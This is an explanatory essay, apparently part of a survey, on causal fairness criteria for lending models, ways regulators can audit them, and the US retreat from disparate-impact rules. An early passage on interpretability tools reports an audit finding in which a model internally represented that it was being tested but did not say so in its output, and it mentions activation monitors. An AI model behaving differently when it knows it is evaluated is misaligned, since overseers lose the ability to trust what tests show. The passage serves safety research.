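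The theorem justifies intervening on complete blocks when their individual values are arbitrary. But it assumes a correct abstraction, so it does not show that a method has found the right blocks, nor does it reduce the number of explanations that Méloux and colleagues found.

### The retreat from complete explanation

Some researchers hope to make networks easier to explain by training them with most of their connections set to zero. Cutting the exclusive-or network from 18 connections to 9 would reduce the number of subsets of connections to search from 262,144 to 512. However, a smaller search can still find several valid circuits, and training networks this way may make them less capable for their size.

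Others think ordinary networks are easier to understand than researchers had assumed. Many researchers believed that networks have too few units and so store unrelated concepts in the same ones, which is called superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the best-known evidence for superposition came from flaws in an early image model and in the tools used to study it. With later improvements in design, 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. If this holds widely, investigators could often study units directly and avoid the errors that learned maps introduce. But a unit that is easy to describe may still have little effect on the output, so investigators would also need interventions.

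Two leading research teams have nevertheless moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that Anthropic's team had mainly pursued a full understanding of networks' mechanisms but now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months.

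Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only their outputs may miss misbehaviour. Investigating real incidents also depends on knowing what a model was representing when it acted. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text has been easier. Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

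*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools. One language model turns activations into a description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

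The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods. The descriptions can also reveal a user's gender when it can be inferred from the conversation, but this does not show that gender affected the output.

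## Separating fair from unfair dependence along causal paths

The lender's formula does not use group as an input, yet its scores average 0.50 in group 0 and 0.35 in group 1. Whether the score "depends on group" has several correct answers, according to which causal paths we count.

### Dividing the lender's gap

The gap of 0.15 comes from where people live. In group 1, 80% live in district 1, compared with 20% of group 0, a difference of 0.6. The formula subtracts 0.1 for living in district 1, which lowers group 1's average by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 relative to group 0's. Living there also reduces the chance of a high income by 0.3, and a high income adds 0.5 to the score, so group 1's relative average falls by another 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.09.

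| Causal path | Part of the gap |
|---|---|
| Group → score | 0 |
| Group → postcode → score | 0.06 |
| Group → postcode → income → score | 0.09 |

The causal graph does not determine which of these paths are unfair, so people who agree on the table can still disagree about fairness. Someone who accepts income but not postcode as a basis for lending will object to the 0.06. Someone who blames segregated housing for the low incomes in district 1 will object to the full 0.15, and someone who considers postcode a legitimate sign of risk may object to neither part.

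The parts have definite sizes because the formula adds its terms. If the lender instead applied the postcode penalty only to people with low incomes, the gap would be 0.126. The direct path from postcode would account for 0.018 of that gap if an analyst changed the postcode on the form first and then let income respond, but 0.036 if income responded first. Auditors of such a formula should state which order they used.

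### The same applicant in another group

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposes a criterion that counts every path from group. A predictor is counterfactually fair if each person's prediction would have had the same distribution had they belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the prediction, y is any value it can take, X is the person's other recorded features, and U is the set of background factors that the causal model leaves unexplained. The subscript A←a′ means setting the person's group to a′.

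Checking the criterion takes three steps. For an applicant from group 1 who lives in district 1, has a low income and scores 0.10, they run as follows:

1. Infer her background factors. In the lender's structural causal model, her district implies that U₁ is below 0.8, and her low income implies that U₂ is at least 0.4.
2. Change her group to 0 and leave the other equations alone.
3. Recompute her score. She would still live in district 1 if U₁ were below 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2/0.8 = 25%, and would then score 0.10 again. Otherwise she would live in district 0, where her expected score is 0.45. Her overall expected score is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.45 ≈ 0.36.

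The lender's formula is therefore not counterfactually fair, although it never uses group. Leaving out a protected attribute can even create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine a place where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone will overcharge them. If the preference for red is the sum of a group effect and aggression, the insurer can subtract the group effect and set prices by aggression alone, but only if it knows each driver's race.

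The criterion applies to individuals because a model that discriminated against half of a group and in favour of the other half could have an average effect of zero.

A predictor always meets the criterion if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. For the lender, these are the background factors. In district 1 only people with U₂ below 0.4 have a high income, whereas in district 0 everyone below 0.7 does. A high income in district 1 is therefore a sign of a lower U₂, so a score based on U₂ would reverse the lender's postcode penalty and rank a high-income applicant from district 1 above one from district 0.

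The lender can't observe U₂. Kusner and colleagues' procedure averages the prediction over the values that fit a person's records, but that average can change with the person's group. For the applicant above, the average value of U₂ is 0.70, and in group 0 it would be expected to fall to about 0.63. The procedure meets the definition exactly only if the records determine the background factors.

### Predicting law-school grades

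Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. The researchers believed that race and sex affected all of these measures, so they could not use any of them directly.

One of their models assumes that an unrecorded variable, "knowledge", affects all three measures and has the same distribution for every race and sex. It predicts first-year grades from its estimate of this variable. Another model subtracts the average effects of race and sex from the earlier grades and the exam score, then predicts first-year grades from what is left.

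| Model | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| What is left after subtracting race and sex effects | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors were 5% to 6% larger than those of the model that used every variable. To see whether the two conventional models were unfair, the researchers generated artificial students from the fitted knowledge model and changed their race or sex. Both models' predictions shifted when race changed, though less for the model that left race out. They barely shifted when sex changed, because sex had little effect on grades or exam scores in the fitted model.

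This experiment shows what would happen if the knowledge model were true, but it does not test the model, which assumes equal knowledge across racial groups. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable could not fully test such equations, which they describe as provisional conjectures.

*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) gives an example in which a plausible model treats someone unfairly. A disability halves the time a student can study, yet her grades are good enough to apply to law school. She would probably have done exceptionally well without the disability. But only the strongest disabled students apply, so their grades may resemble those of other applicants. A model fitted to applicants could then find that disability has no effect on grades and treat her as average.

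Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that the model can include the assumption that nobody's grades would be worse without the disability. A sensible fair predictor will then never rank her below a non-disabled applicant with the same grades. That answers part of the objection, but how far above that applicant she should rank depends on the size of the disability's effect on grades, which may not be possible to estimate from applicants' records.

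Silva, who helped to devise counterfactual fairness, considers another criticism more fundamental. Prejudiced customers may make a business owner more likely to default. A lender that ignores this could leave her with a debt she cannot repay. Silva answers that society could share the cost of such failures, for example through public funds or tax incentives for banks, but whether it should cannot be determined from a causal model.

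### Accepting some paths and rejecting others

A difference in outcomes can violate counterfactual fairness even when many people accept it. At the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women's admission rate was slightly higher than men's. An analyst who regards the choice of department as the applicant's own may accept the path from gender through department to admission and object only to a direct effect of gender.

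Path-specific fairness requires that the protected attribute have no effect along the paths judged unfair. The analyst changes the attribute along those paths, keeps its actual value along the others, and recomputes the prediction. Suppose the unfair path runs from group through postcode directly to the score. The low-income applicant from district 1 keeps her income, but the postcode on her form has a 75% chance of changing to district 0. Her expected score rises from 0.10 to 0.175, compared with 0.36 when her group is changed along every path.

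Other methods divide effects more coarsely. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) separates direct effects, indirect effects through other variables, and spurious effects from common causes of the attribute and the outcome. For the lender, these are 0, 0.15 and 0. *FairPFN* (2025) describes a related framework by Plečko and Bareinboim, in which the analyst sorts variables into broad roles instead of drawing a full graph. This requires less knowledge, but a single indirect effect of 0.15 would not help someone who accepts influence through income but not through postcode.

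In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) have the analyst judge variables instead of paths. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory, such as choice of department. A predictor shows unresolved discrimination if a path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. If income is the only resolving variable, the lender's score fails because of the path through postcode alone. Deleting the postcode penalty would fix this and leave a gap of 0.09. If postcode is also a resolving variable, the original formula passes.

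This approach suspects every path unless something justifies it. Kilbertus and colleagues also describe a more permissive approach, which accepts every path unless it passes through a variable that the analyst has labelled a proxy. A predictor R shows no proxy discrimination if intervening on the proxy P never changes the distribution of predictions:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′

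If the proxy affects none of the other inputs, deleting it is enough. In the lender's case, postcode affects income, so even without the postcode field, moving someone to district 1 would lower their expected score by 0.15. To cancel this effect, the lender would have to keep the field and add 0.15 for district 1 instead of subtracting 0.10. The average score would then be 0.55 in both districts and both groups, although the full definition also requires the spread of scores to match.

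With income as the resolving variable, the new formula would still fail the test for unresolved discrimination, because postcode would now raise group 1's scores directly. A lender cannot meet both standards by adjusting the postcode term, so which formula passes depends on the choice of labels.

### Identical data, different verdicts

A statistical criterion does not remove the need for these judgements. Equalized odds, for example, requires the score to have the same distribution in each group among people with the same outcome, such as those who repay their loans. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced this criterion and showed its limits using two situations that produce identical data.

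In both situations the groups are equally large, with A equal to 1 or −1, and 88% of people in group 1 repay a loan, against 12% in group −1. The situations differ in what the lender knows and why it predicts repayment:

- **Financial record and language.** An applicant's financial record reflects whether they will repay, plus some noise. The language they speak at home reveals their group but is otherwise irrelevant to repayment. The most accurate score is the financial record plus A, which the lender can work out from language.
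- **Income.** Repayment depends only on income, and incomes differ between groups. The most accurate score is income alone.

In the situation with language, two applicants with the same financial record of 0.5 can score 1.5 and −0.5 because they belong to different groups. Their chances of repaying are 95% and 27%. In the situation with income, two people whose incomes are 1.5 and −0.5 on a suitable scale have the same scores and chances of repaying. Many people would call the difference in scores profiling in the first situation and reasonable in the second.

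Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that group, repayment and score have the same joint distribution in both situations. Any test based on these three variables must therefore give the same result for both. Both scores fail equalized odds, and subtracting A corrects both. In the language situation, this leaves the financial record, which seems fair, but in the income situation it adjusts people's incomes up or down according to their group.

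Recording all the features may not help. The data are consistent with income always equalling the financial record plus A, in which case the logs would not show which of the three the score used. Kilbertus and colleagues build on this example to prove that, in general, no criterion based only on the data can determine whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination.

The two causal graphs imply different independences, so the data match only because the numbers cancel exactly. Such coincidences are rare in nature, but Kilbertus and colleagues point out that developers create them when they design predictors to cancel the influence of group. An auditor with query access could change the language field and see whether the score moved, but couldn't use queries to settle whether income is an acceptable reason for the groups to score differently.

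### When the records omit a common cause

To judge each path correctly, an auditor also needs a record of the common causes. Suppose another lender's scores are 0.10 lower in group 1, where incomes are $5,000 lower on average. Within each group, scores are 0.02 higher for every extra $1,000 of income. An auditor who considers income a fair basis for lending might conclude that income explains the whole gap, since 5 × 0.02 = 0.10.

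But suppose the formula also uses family wealth, which the auditor's logs omit. Wealth is equally common in both groups, and wealthier people tend to have higher incomes. If an extra $1,000 of income really adds only 0.01 to the score, income accounts for 0.05 of the gap. The other 0.05 comes through a path the auditor has not examined. The total gap is still 0.10, but half of it now needs explaining, so a verdict of no unfairness is no longer justified.

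*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) studies how such hidden causes can affect a predictor designed to be counterfactually fair. The causal model gives each variable as a function of its causes plus an error term, and a hidden common cause makes the error terms of two variables correlated. The researchers calculated how unfair the predictor could be at each strength of correlation.

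*Causal fairness under unobserved confounding* (2023) notes that the 2019 analysis allows hidden common causes of the other features, but not of those features and the protected attribute. The 2023 method covers more kinds of hidden cause.

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) measures the harm along a chosen path by simulating interventions, then recalculates the result under different assumptions in a sensitivity analysis. A finding of harm that held under a wide range of assumptions about hidden causes would be hard to dismiss. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* calculates bounds instead of single figures and applies them to COMPAS. Its results also show that the choice of fairness measure can change the conclusion.

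With query access, the second lender's auditor could edit the income field and find that an extra $1,000 adds 0.01 to the model's output. The auditor could not learn from these edits whether group or some hidden cause explains the difference in incomes.

### Whether counterfactual fairness is just equal outcomes

Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no decision, this means approving the same share of each group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that demographic parity is nearly equivalent to counterfactual fairness. If the two were equivalent, most of the work above would be unnecessary, because demographic parity needs no causal model.

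Half of their argument is widely accepted for simple models. If a predictor uses only background factors, and those factors are independent of group, its predictions must have the same distribution in every group. So the lender's gap of 0.15 is enough to show, without any calculation about individuals, that its formula is not counterfactually fair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for the admissions example when there is no confounding. It also points out that demographic parity can mislead in this example, because overall admission rates can differ even if every department treats men and women alike.

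The implication fails when there is a hidden common cause. Suppose birthplace influences both an applicant's group and their district, and group affects nothing. The lender's records could look the same as before, but changing someone's group would leave their postcode, income and score unchanged, so the formula would be counterfactually fair despite the gap of 0.15. Kusner and colleagues suggest that the analyst should usually protect the common cause too, just as someone who protects race should protect the mother's race. Silva stresses that the definition does not require this, because choosing what to protect is a value judgement.

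Two people could therefore apply the same criterion to the same lender and disagree because they believe different things about birthplace. *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) treats such disagreement as a general feature of fairness criteria, since their results depend on the causal model of the person applying them.

In the more contentious half of their argument, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, declare its output to be a background factor, and choose a causal model in which group membership does not affect that factor. The predictor is then counterfactually fair in the chosen model. Silva objects that calling a calculated number a background factor does not make it a cause of anything.

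Silva's counterexample is easiest to see with a test on which group 0 averages 50 and group 1 averages 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. A predictor reports how many standard deviations a score is above its group's average, so its predictions have the same distribution in both groups. Someone in group 0 who scores 60 gets a prediction of 1. If everyone would keep the same relative position in the other group, she would have scored 70 there and still received a prediction of 1. But if relative positions in the two groups have a correlation of 0.5, her expected prediction in group 1 is 0.5. Nobody can measure this correlation, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups.

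Rosenblatt and Witter cite an earlier proof that parity can fall short of counterfactual fairness when someone else has fixed the causal model, and say that they consider a developer who may choose it. Their theorem is correct on those terms, but "basically equivalent" is misleading for an auditor, who has to judge how a machine-learning model treats people in the actual world. In practice, the theorem means that a developer can obtain a certificate of counterfactual fairness by choosing a convenient causal model, so the auditor needs to examine the causal model as well as the certificate.

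Rosenblatt and Witter also report that two simple methods for equalizing the groups' predictions were fairer, more accurate and faster than three algorithms for counterfactual fairness. One of the simple methods rescales each group's results to match the overall average and spread. Silva replies that the comparison confuses the definition of counterfactual fairness with badly specified causal models. For one of the three algorithms, they just deleted the protected attributes, which Kusner and colleagues had explicitly rejected as a way to achieve fairness.

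Recent work treats counterfactual fairness and demographic parity as related but distinct. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proves that, in its causal model, counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity among people who share the value of another variable, calculated from their features and group. Parity across the whole population is generally not enough. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that satisfies demographic parity by admitting equal shares of men and women, but admits only women who faced few barriers.

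### Whether a causal model can change someone's race

All of these calculations set a person's group to another value, and many critics doubt that this makes sense for race. The statistician Paul Holland held that there is "no causation without manipulation", and nobody can assign a person a race. *Fairness Through Causal Awareness* (2018) describes two replies. VanderWeele and Robinson reinterpret the effect of race as the effect of changing related things that people could manipulate. Sen and Wasow treat race as a bundle of parts, some of which an experimenter could change separately.

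Kusner and colleagues similarly regard an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. They cite experiments that change only the name on a job application and so change how an employer perceives the applicant's race. They think it is counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) objects to this reply on the grounds that, before supposing that someone had a different race, the analyst must say what race is and what a version of that person with another race would be like. The lender example avoids this difficulty only because its equations stipulate what group affects.

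A deeper objection is that race is a social category made up partly of the circumstances that go with it. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that if neighbourhood and treatment by the police are part of what it means to be Black in America, an experiment that holds them fixed has removed part of race itself. On this view, discrimination cannot be the effect of changing only race.

Silva rejects the broader claim that race is too complex to be a cause, arguing that the effects of particular aspects of race can be studied even though no single intervention changes all of them. This is a good answer to someone who denies that race has any effects, but an auditor still has to decide which aspects to vary.

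*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) accepts much of Kohler-Hausmann's criticism but still uses a causal model. It distinguishes changing only the protected attribute from also changing whatever depends on it, and prefers the second if the attribute is socially constructed. For the lender, changing only the attribute has no effect, whereas under the broader change postcode and income can change too.

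*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) represents race as a high-level variable that summarizes more detailed ones, using causal abstraction, which researchers also apply to the internals of neural networks. This makes each analyst's view of what race consists of explicit enough for others to dispute, though it does not settle the question. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) looks for criteria that do not intervene on race. It compares them with the usual criteria on the law-school data and finds that the choice can affect how a predictor is judged.

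In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) argues that both sides wrongly assume a causal effect must hold everything else equal. Leavitt defines the effect of race as an effect on the person making the decision. A prosecutor might respond differently to a Black suspect's file than to a white suspect's, and we can compare the two responses without changing anyone's race.

Both files could describe arrests in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. Or the white suspect's file could describe an arrest on the rich and largely white Upper East Side, which is more typical of white suspects. Comparing files from the same neighbourhood gives an all-else-equal effect, while letting neighbourhood vary as it does between racial groups gives a within-race effect. Leavitt proves that the same randomized experiment can estimate both effects, along with mixtures that hold only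 some features equal.

The choice of which effect to estimate can change a finding. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning to see whether Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates. The all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the within-race effect was positive and statistically significant.

The lender's three answers fit this scheme. The all-else-equal effect of group is 0. The effect is 0.06 when the applications have the same mix of incomes but each group's own mix of postcodes, and 0.15 when they have each group's full mix of postcodes and incomes. An auditor with query access and population records could calculate all three without imagining a change in anyone's group. These figures describe how the lender responds to different applications, but they don't explain why the applications differ. If birthplace alone explained why more of group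 1 lived in district 1, the within-group effect would still be 0.15, even though the formula would be counterfactually fair.

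## What a regulator can check with limited access

A bank may answer a regulator's queries but refuse to hand over a model it regards as a trade secret. In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) work out what else the regulator would need. They propose that the bank disclose which inputs its model uses and how it computes them from data about applicants. The regulator can query the model and see past applicants' data, while the bank keeps the rest of the model's design private.

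### Sensitive and allowed variables

The regulator starts with a list of sensitive variables, such as race and sex, usually taken from the law. The bank can then ask the regulator to "allow" certain inputs, meaning the model may use them even though they are correlated with a sensitive variable. The bank must justify each request by business necessity, for example by showing that it would have to stop lending if it could not consider salaries. Some requests are hard to judge. Chockler and Halpern cite a state government that prefers budget analysts from prestigious universities because they have done best in the past, although this puts African American applicants at a disadvantage.

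Chockler and Halpern define a system as fair if changing an applicant's sensitive variables never changes the decision while the allowed inputs stay fixed. Because the regulator knows all the inputs, they require the outcome itself to stay the same for every possible applicant, whereas most causal definitions of fairness require only that the probability of each outcome stay the same.

An unfair system can pass a fairness test if the regulator allows it to use a particular input. Suppose a bank approves all small loans but requires a high salary for large ones, and every man in its data has a high salary and every woman a low one. If the bank's software infers salary from sex, changing a woman's recorded sex would get her a large loan, so the system is unfair. But if the regulator allows salary as an input, the test keeps her salary low when it changes her sex, and the system passes.

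Allowing an input can also make a fair system fail. Suppose another bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, and its software records women as low in both salary and impulsivity, and men as high in both. The bank approves everyone, so it is fair. But if the regulator allows salary, changing a woman's recorded sex leaves her salary low and makes her impulsivity high, and the bank turns her down.

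### Testing for proxies

Changing the sensitive fields would reveal nothing about the lender from the earlier examples, because its formula does not use group. A bank might also infer applicants' religion from the holidays they mention on social media. Changing the religion on the form would not change their posts, so the decision would stay the same. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a test of whether the disallowed inputs, meaning those the regulator has not allowed, reveal more about a sensitive variable than the allowed inputs already do:

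|P(X = x | V = v) − P(X = x | Y = y, V = v)| / sd(X) < ε

Here X is a sensitive variable, V an allowed input, Y a disallowed one, sd(X) the standard deviation of X, and ε a threshold the regulator chooses. The condition must hold for every combination of variables and values that enough applicants share.

If the regulator allows income but not postcode, the lender fails. About 42% of its high-income applicants belong to group 1, but among those who live in district 1 the share is 80%. The difference of 38 percentage points is about 0.76 standard deviations, far above a threshold of, say, 0.1.

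Testing each input alone is not enough. Chockler and Halpern describe a case in which equal shares of men and women own pets, but pet ownership is correlated with salary only among men. Suppose that half of all applicants are women, and that half of each sex have a high salary. Among men, 90% of those with high salaries own a pet, compared with 10% of those with low salaries. Among women, half own a pet at either salary. Women then make up half of the applicants without a pet and half of those with a high salary, but 83% of those with both a high salary and no pet.

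The test measures how well the inputs reveal an applicant's sex, whether or not the model uses that information. A bank could fail because it records pet ownership, even if its model ignores the answer. A regulator could discover that the model ignores it by editing the field and seeing whether the output changes. With hundreds of inputs, some combination will probably reveal almost anyone's sex, so nearly every large credit model could fail under a strict threshold. The regulator would then have to allow many inputs or accept a loose threshold, and either choice would make the test less informative.

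### Small groups and hidden digits

Chockler and Halpern call the applicants who share a combination of values a bucket. Their test is also limited to buckets large enough for statistics to be meaningful. Twenty yes-or-no inputs make more than a million buckets, so most would be empty even at a bank with 100,000 applicants. Estimating the share of women in a bucket to within 5 percentage points, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.1, takes about 385 people. In a bucket of ten from a balanced population, eight or more would be women about 5% of the time by chance.

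The regulator can merge buckets, for example by treating everyone aged 30 to 40 alike. But merging can hide a proxy. If the regulator merged high and low salaries in the pet example, pet ownership would again appear to reveal nothing. Chockler and Halpern also worry that a bank with better machine-learning software than the regulator could find proxies the regulator misses.

Disclosing how the bank computes its inputs matters because an allowed input can conceal a sensitive one. In one example, a bank converts all salaries into an internal currency and replaces the last digit with 0 for men and 1 for women. A salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321, and the model can base its decision entirely on sex. The fairness test would not catch this, because it holds the allowed salary fixed, including the last digit. A regulator who recomputed salaries from a sample of applications could notice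 the discrepancy.

The regulator should also enter past applicants' data into the model and check that it reproduces the bank's actual decisions. A mismatch could mean that the bank uses an undeclared input, or that the model it showed the regulator is not the one it uses.

### A hard problem with manageable cases

Chockler and Halpern prove that deciding whether a system is fair is co-NP-complete, even with a single sensitive variable. Once a regulator has found one applicant whose decision changes with their sex, it can prove the system unfair with two queries. No known method gives a comparably short proof of fairness for every fair system. Chockler and Halpern's argument uses a system much like the earlier program whose treatment of one group depends on a long logical formula.

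They argue that the problem is manageable because a regulator can concentrate on real applicants. A model with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible applications, but a bank might have only 100,000 applicants. With two sexes, six racial categories and three marital statuses, the regulator needs at most 35 extra queries for each applicant, or 3.5 million in total. Anyone who complains of discrimination can have their own case checked the same way.

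This is a sensible way to run an audit, but it gives up the strict definition's guarantee for every possible applicant. A bank could pass this year and discriminate against someone with an unusual application next year. The argument is also weaker for proxies. Chockler and Halpern expect machine learning to find them in a reasonable time, but leave this for later work.

### How much each input adds to a gap

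Datta, Sen and Zick's *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016) measures how much each input matters, which a pass-or-fail result does not show. The method replaces one input with random draws from the population, keeps the others fixed, and records how much a chosen quantity changes, such as the difference in outcomes between two groups.

For the lender, redrawing postcodes at random reduces the gap in average scores by 0.06, and redrawing incomes reduces it by 0.09. These figures match the earlier breakdown of the gap by causal path, but the auditor can calculate them without a causal graph. When inputs interact, the influence of one can depend on which others the auditor has already redrawn, so Datta and colleagues use Shapley values to average over the possible orders.

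A variable that the model never receives has no influence by this measure, even if the model uses proxies for it. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler and colleagues, 2016) proposes editing the other inputs until they no longer reveal the variable. The auditor then runs the unchanged model on the edited data and measures how much accuracy it loses. For the lender, the edits would make each combination of postcode and income equally common in both groups, which would remove the whole gap of 0.15.

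A loss of accuracy does not show that the model treats anyone unfairly, since the edits may also remove legitimate information about who will repay. Adler and colleagues' procedure edits inputs one at a time, so it could leave in place a revealing combination, such as pets and salary.

### How many queries an audit needs

An auditor can measure a gap between groups with relatively few queries. Estimating the difference between two groups' approval rates to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence requires about 770 randomly chosen applications from each group, however complicated the model is. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many.

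Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, try to improve auditing by choosing informative queries. Their auditor has a pool of real cases and learns how the model's outputs compare across groups, without reconstructing the model. It reports the largest gap between any two groups, which group the model favours, and where in the input space the disparities are greatest.

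The number of queries provably depends on the intergroup star number, which is roughly the size of the largest set of comparisons between groups in which any one could come out differently while all the others stayed the same. If it is small, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. If it is large, the auditor has to check many comparisons separately, and ten times the precision can take about ten times as many queries, compared with a hundred times as many for random sampling. These guarantees assume that the auditor knows what class of models the owner's model belongs to.

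Ajarra and Basu's method can also tolerate some dishonesty. It works even if the owner watches the auditor's estimate and alters answers to hide a disparity, as long as the owner corrupts each part of an answer with a probability below one half. An owner who lied consistently would defeat it, so the auditor would still need to compare the answers with real decisions.

The choice of measure matters as much as the number of queries. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) aims to estimate unfairness in language models within a fixed limit on queries. It measures how often the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one within each group, then takes the difference between the groups. If a lender subtracted 0.2 from the score of everyone in group 1, even a perfect estimate of this measure would miss the open discrimination, because the order within each group would stay the same.

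### Matching evidence to legal tests

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, using a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) represents direct discrimination as an arrow from the attribute to the decision, and indirect discrimination as a path through another variable. These categories don't match US law exactly, because disparate impact concerns a policy's effect on a group. A gap in decisions between groups might count as disparate impact even if applicants' postcodes differed because of a hidden common cause of group and postcode, rather than because of group itself.

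Each legal question requires different evidence:

| Legal question | Useful evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the decision depend on the attribute itself? | Decisions that change when only the attribute changes | Queries |
| Did the lender choose a proxy in order to discriminate? | Emails, design records, odd steps in computing inputs | Company documents and input rules |
| Does a neutral policy disadvantage a group? | Approval rates by group | Logs with group labels |
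| Does the policy serve a business need? | How well the disputed input predicts repayment | Loan outcomes |
| Would a less discriminatory alternative work as well? | Accuracy and group gaps of other models | Training data, or cooperation from the developer |

Suppose the lender approves scores above 0.65. Only high-income applicants from district 0 qualify, and they make up 56% of group 0 and 14% of group 1. Editing the group field changes nothing, so queries provide no evidence of disparate treatment. Under a disparate-impact test, the lender would have to justify the postcode penalty. If high-income applicants repaid equally often in both districts, the lender could drop the penalty and approve 64% of group 0 and 46% of group 1 without taking on riskier borrowers. An auditor could not compare repayment rates from queries alone, because the model's outputs do not show who repaid.

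### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. The Act's implementing regulation had included an "effects test" for disparate impact since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Under this test, a practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means.

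In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from its credit rules. The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026), makes neutral criteria unlawful only if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of protected characteristics. It took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Venable adds that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

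The bureau mainly argues that the Act, unlike some other civil rights laws, contains no language about the effects of a lender's actions. It also worries that fear of liability pushes lenders to consider race when they design policies. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments came from opponents. Some argued that Congress had meant to include an effects test, citing a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. Others warned that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision.

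The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. The CFPB counts two federal appeals courts that found it does, though one of those decisions was later vacated on other grounds, and two that assumed so without deciding. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

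Other federal agencies have made similar changes. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, August 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had ended its enforcement of disparate-impact claims. But mortgage lenders can still face such claims, because the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact remains in force. Some state laws also recognize them.

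The new credit rule makes intent much more important for an auditor. A proxy test can show that postcode reveals race, and queries can show that the model uses postcode, but neither shows why the lender included it. Rewriting the last digit of a salary to record sex would be strong evidence of intent, but using an ordinary postcode would not. If a lender kept a proxy after an audit warned about it, a court might treat that as evidence of intent, but the rule does not settle this. The bureau also left the courts to decide whether statistical imbalances alone can establish disparate treatment.

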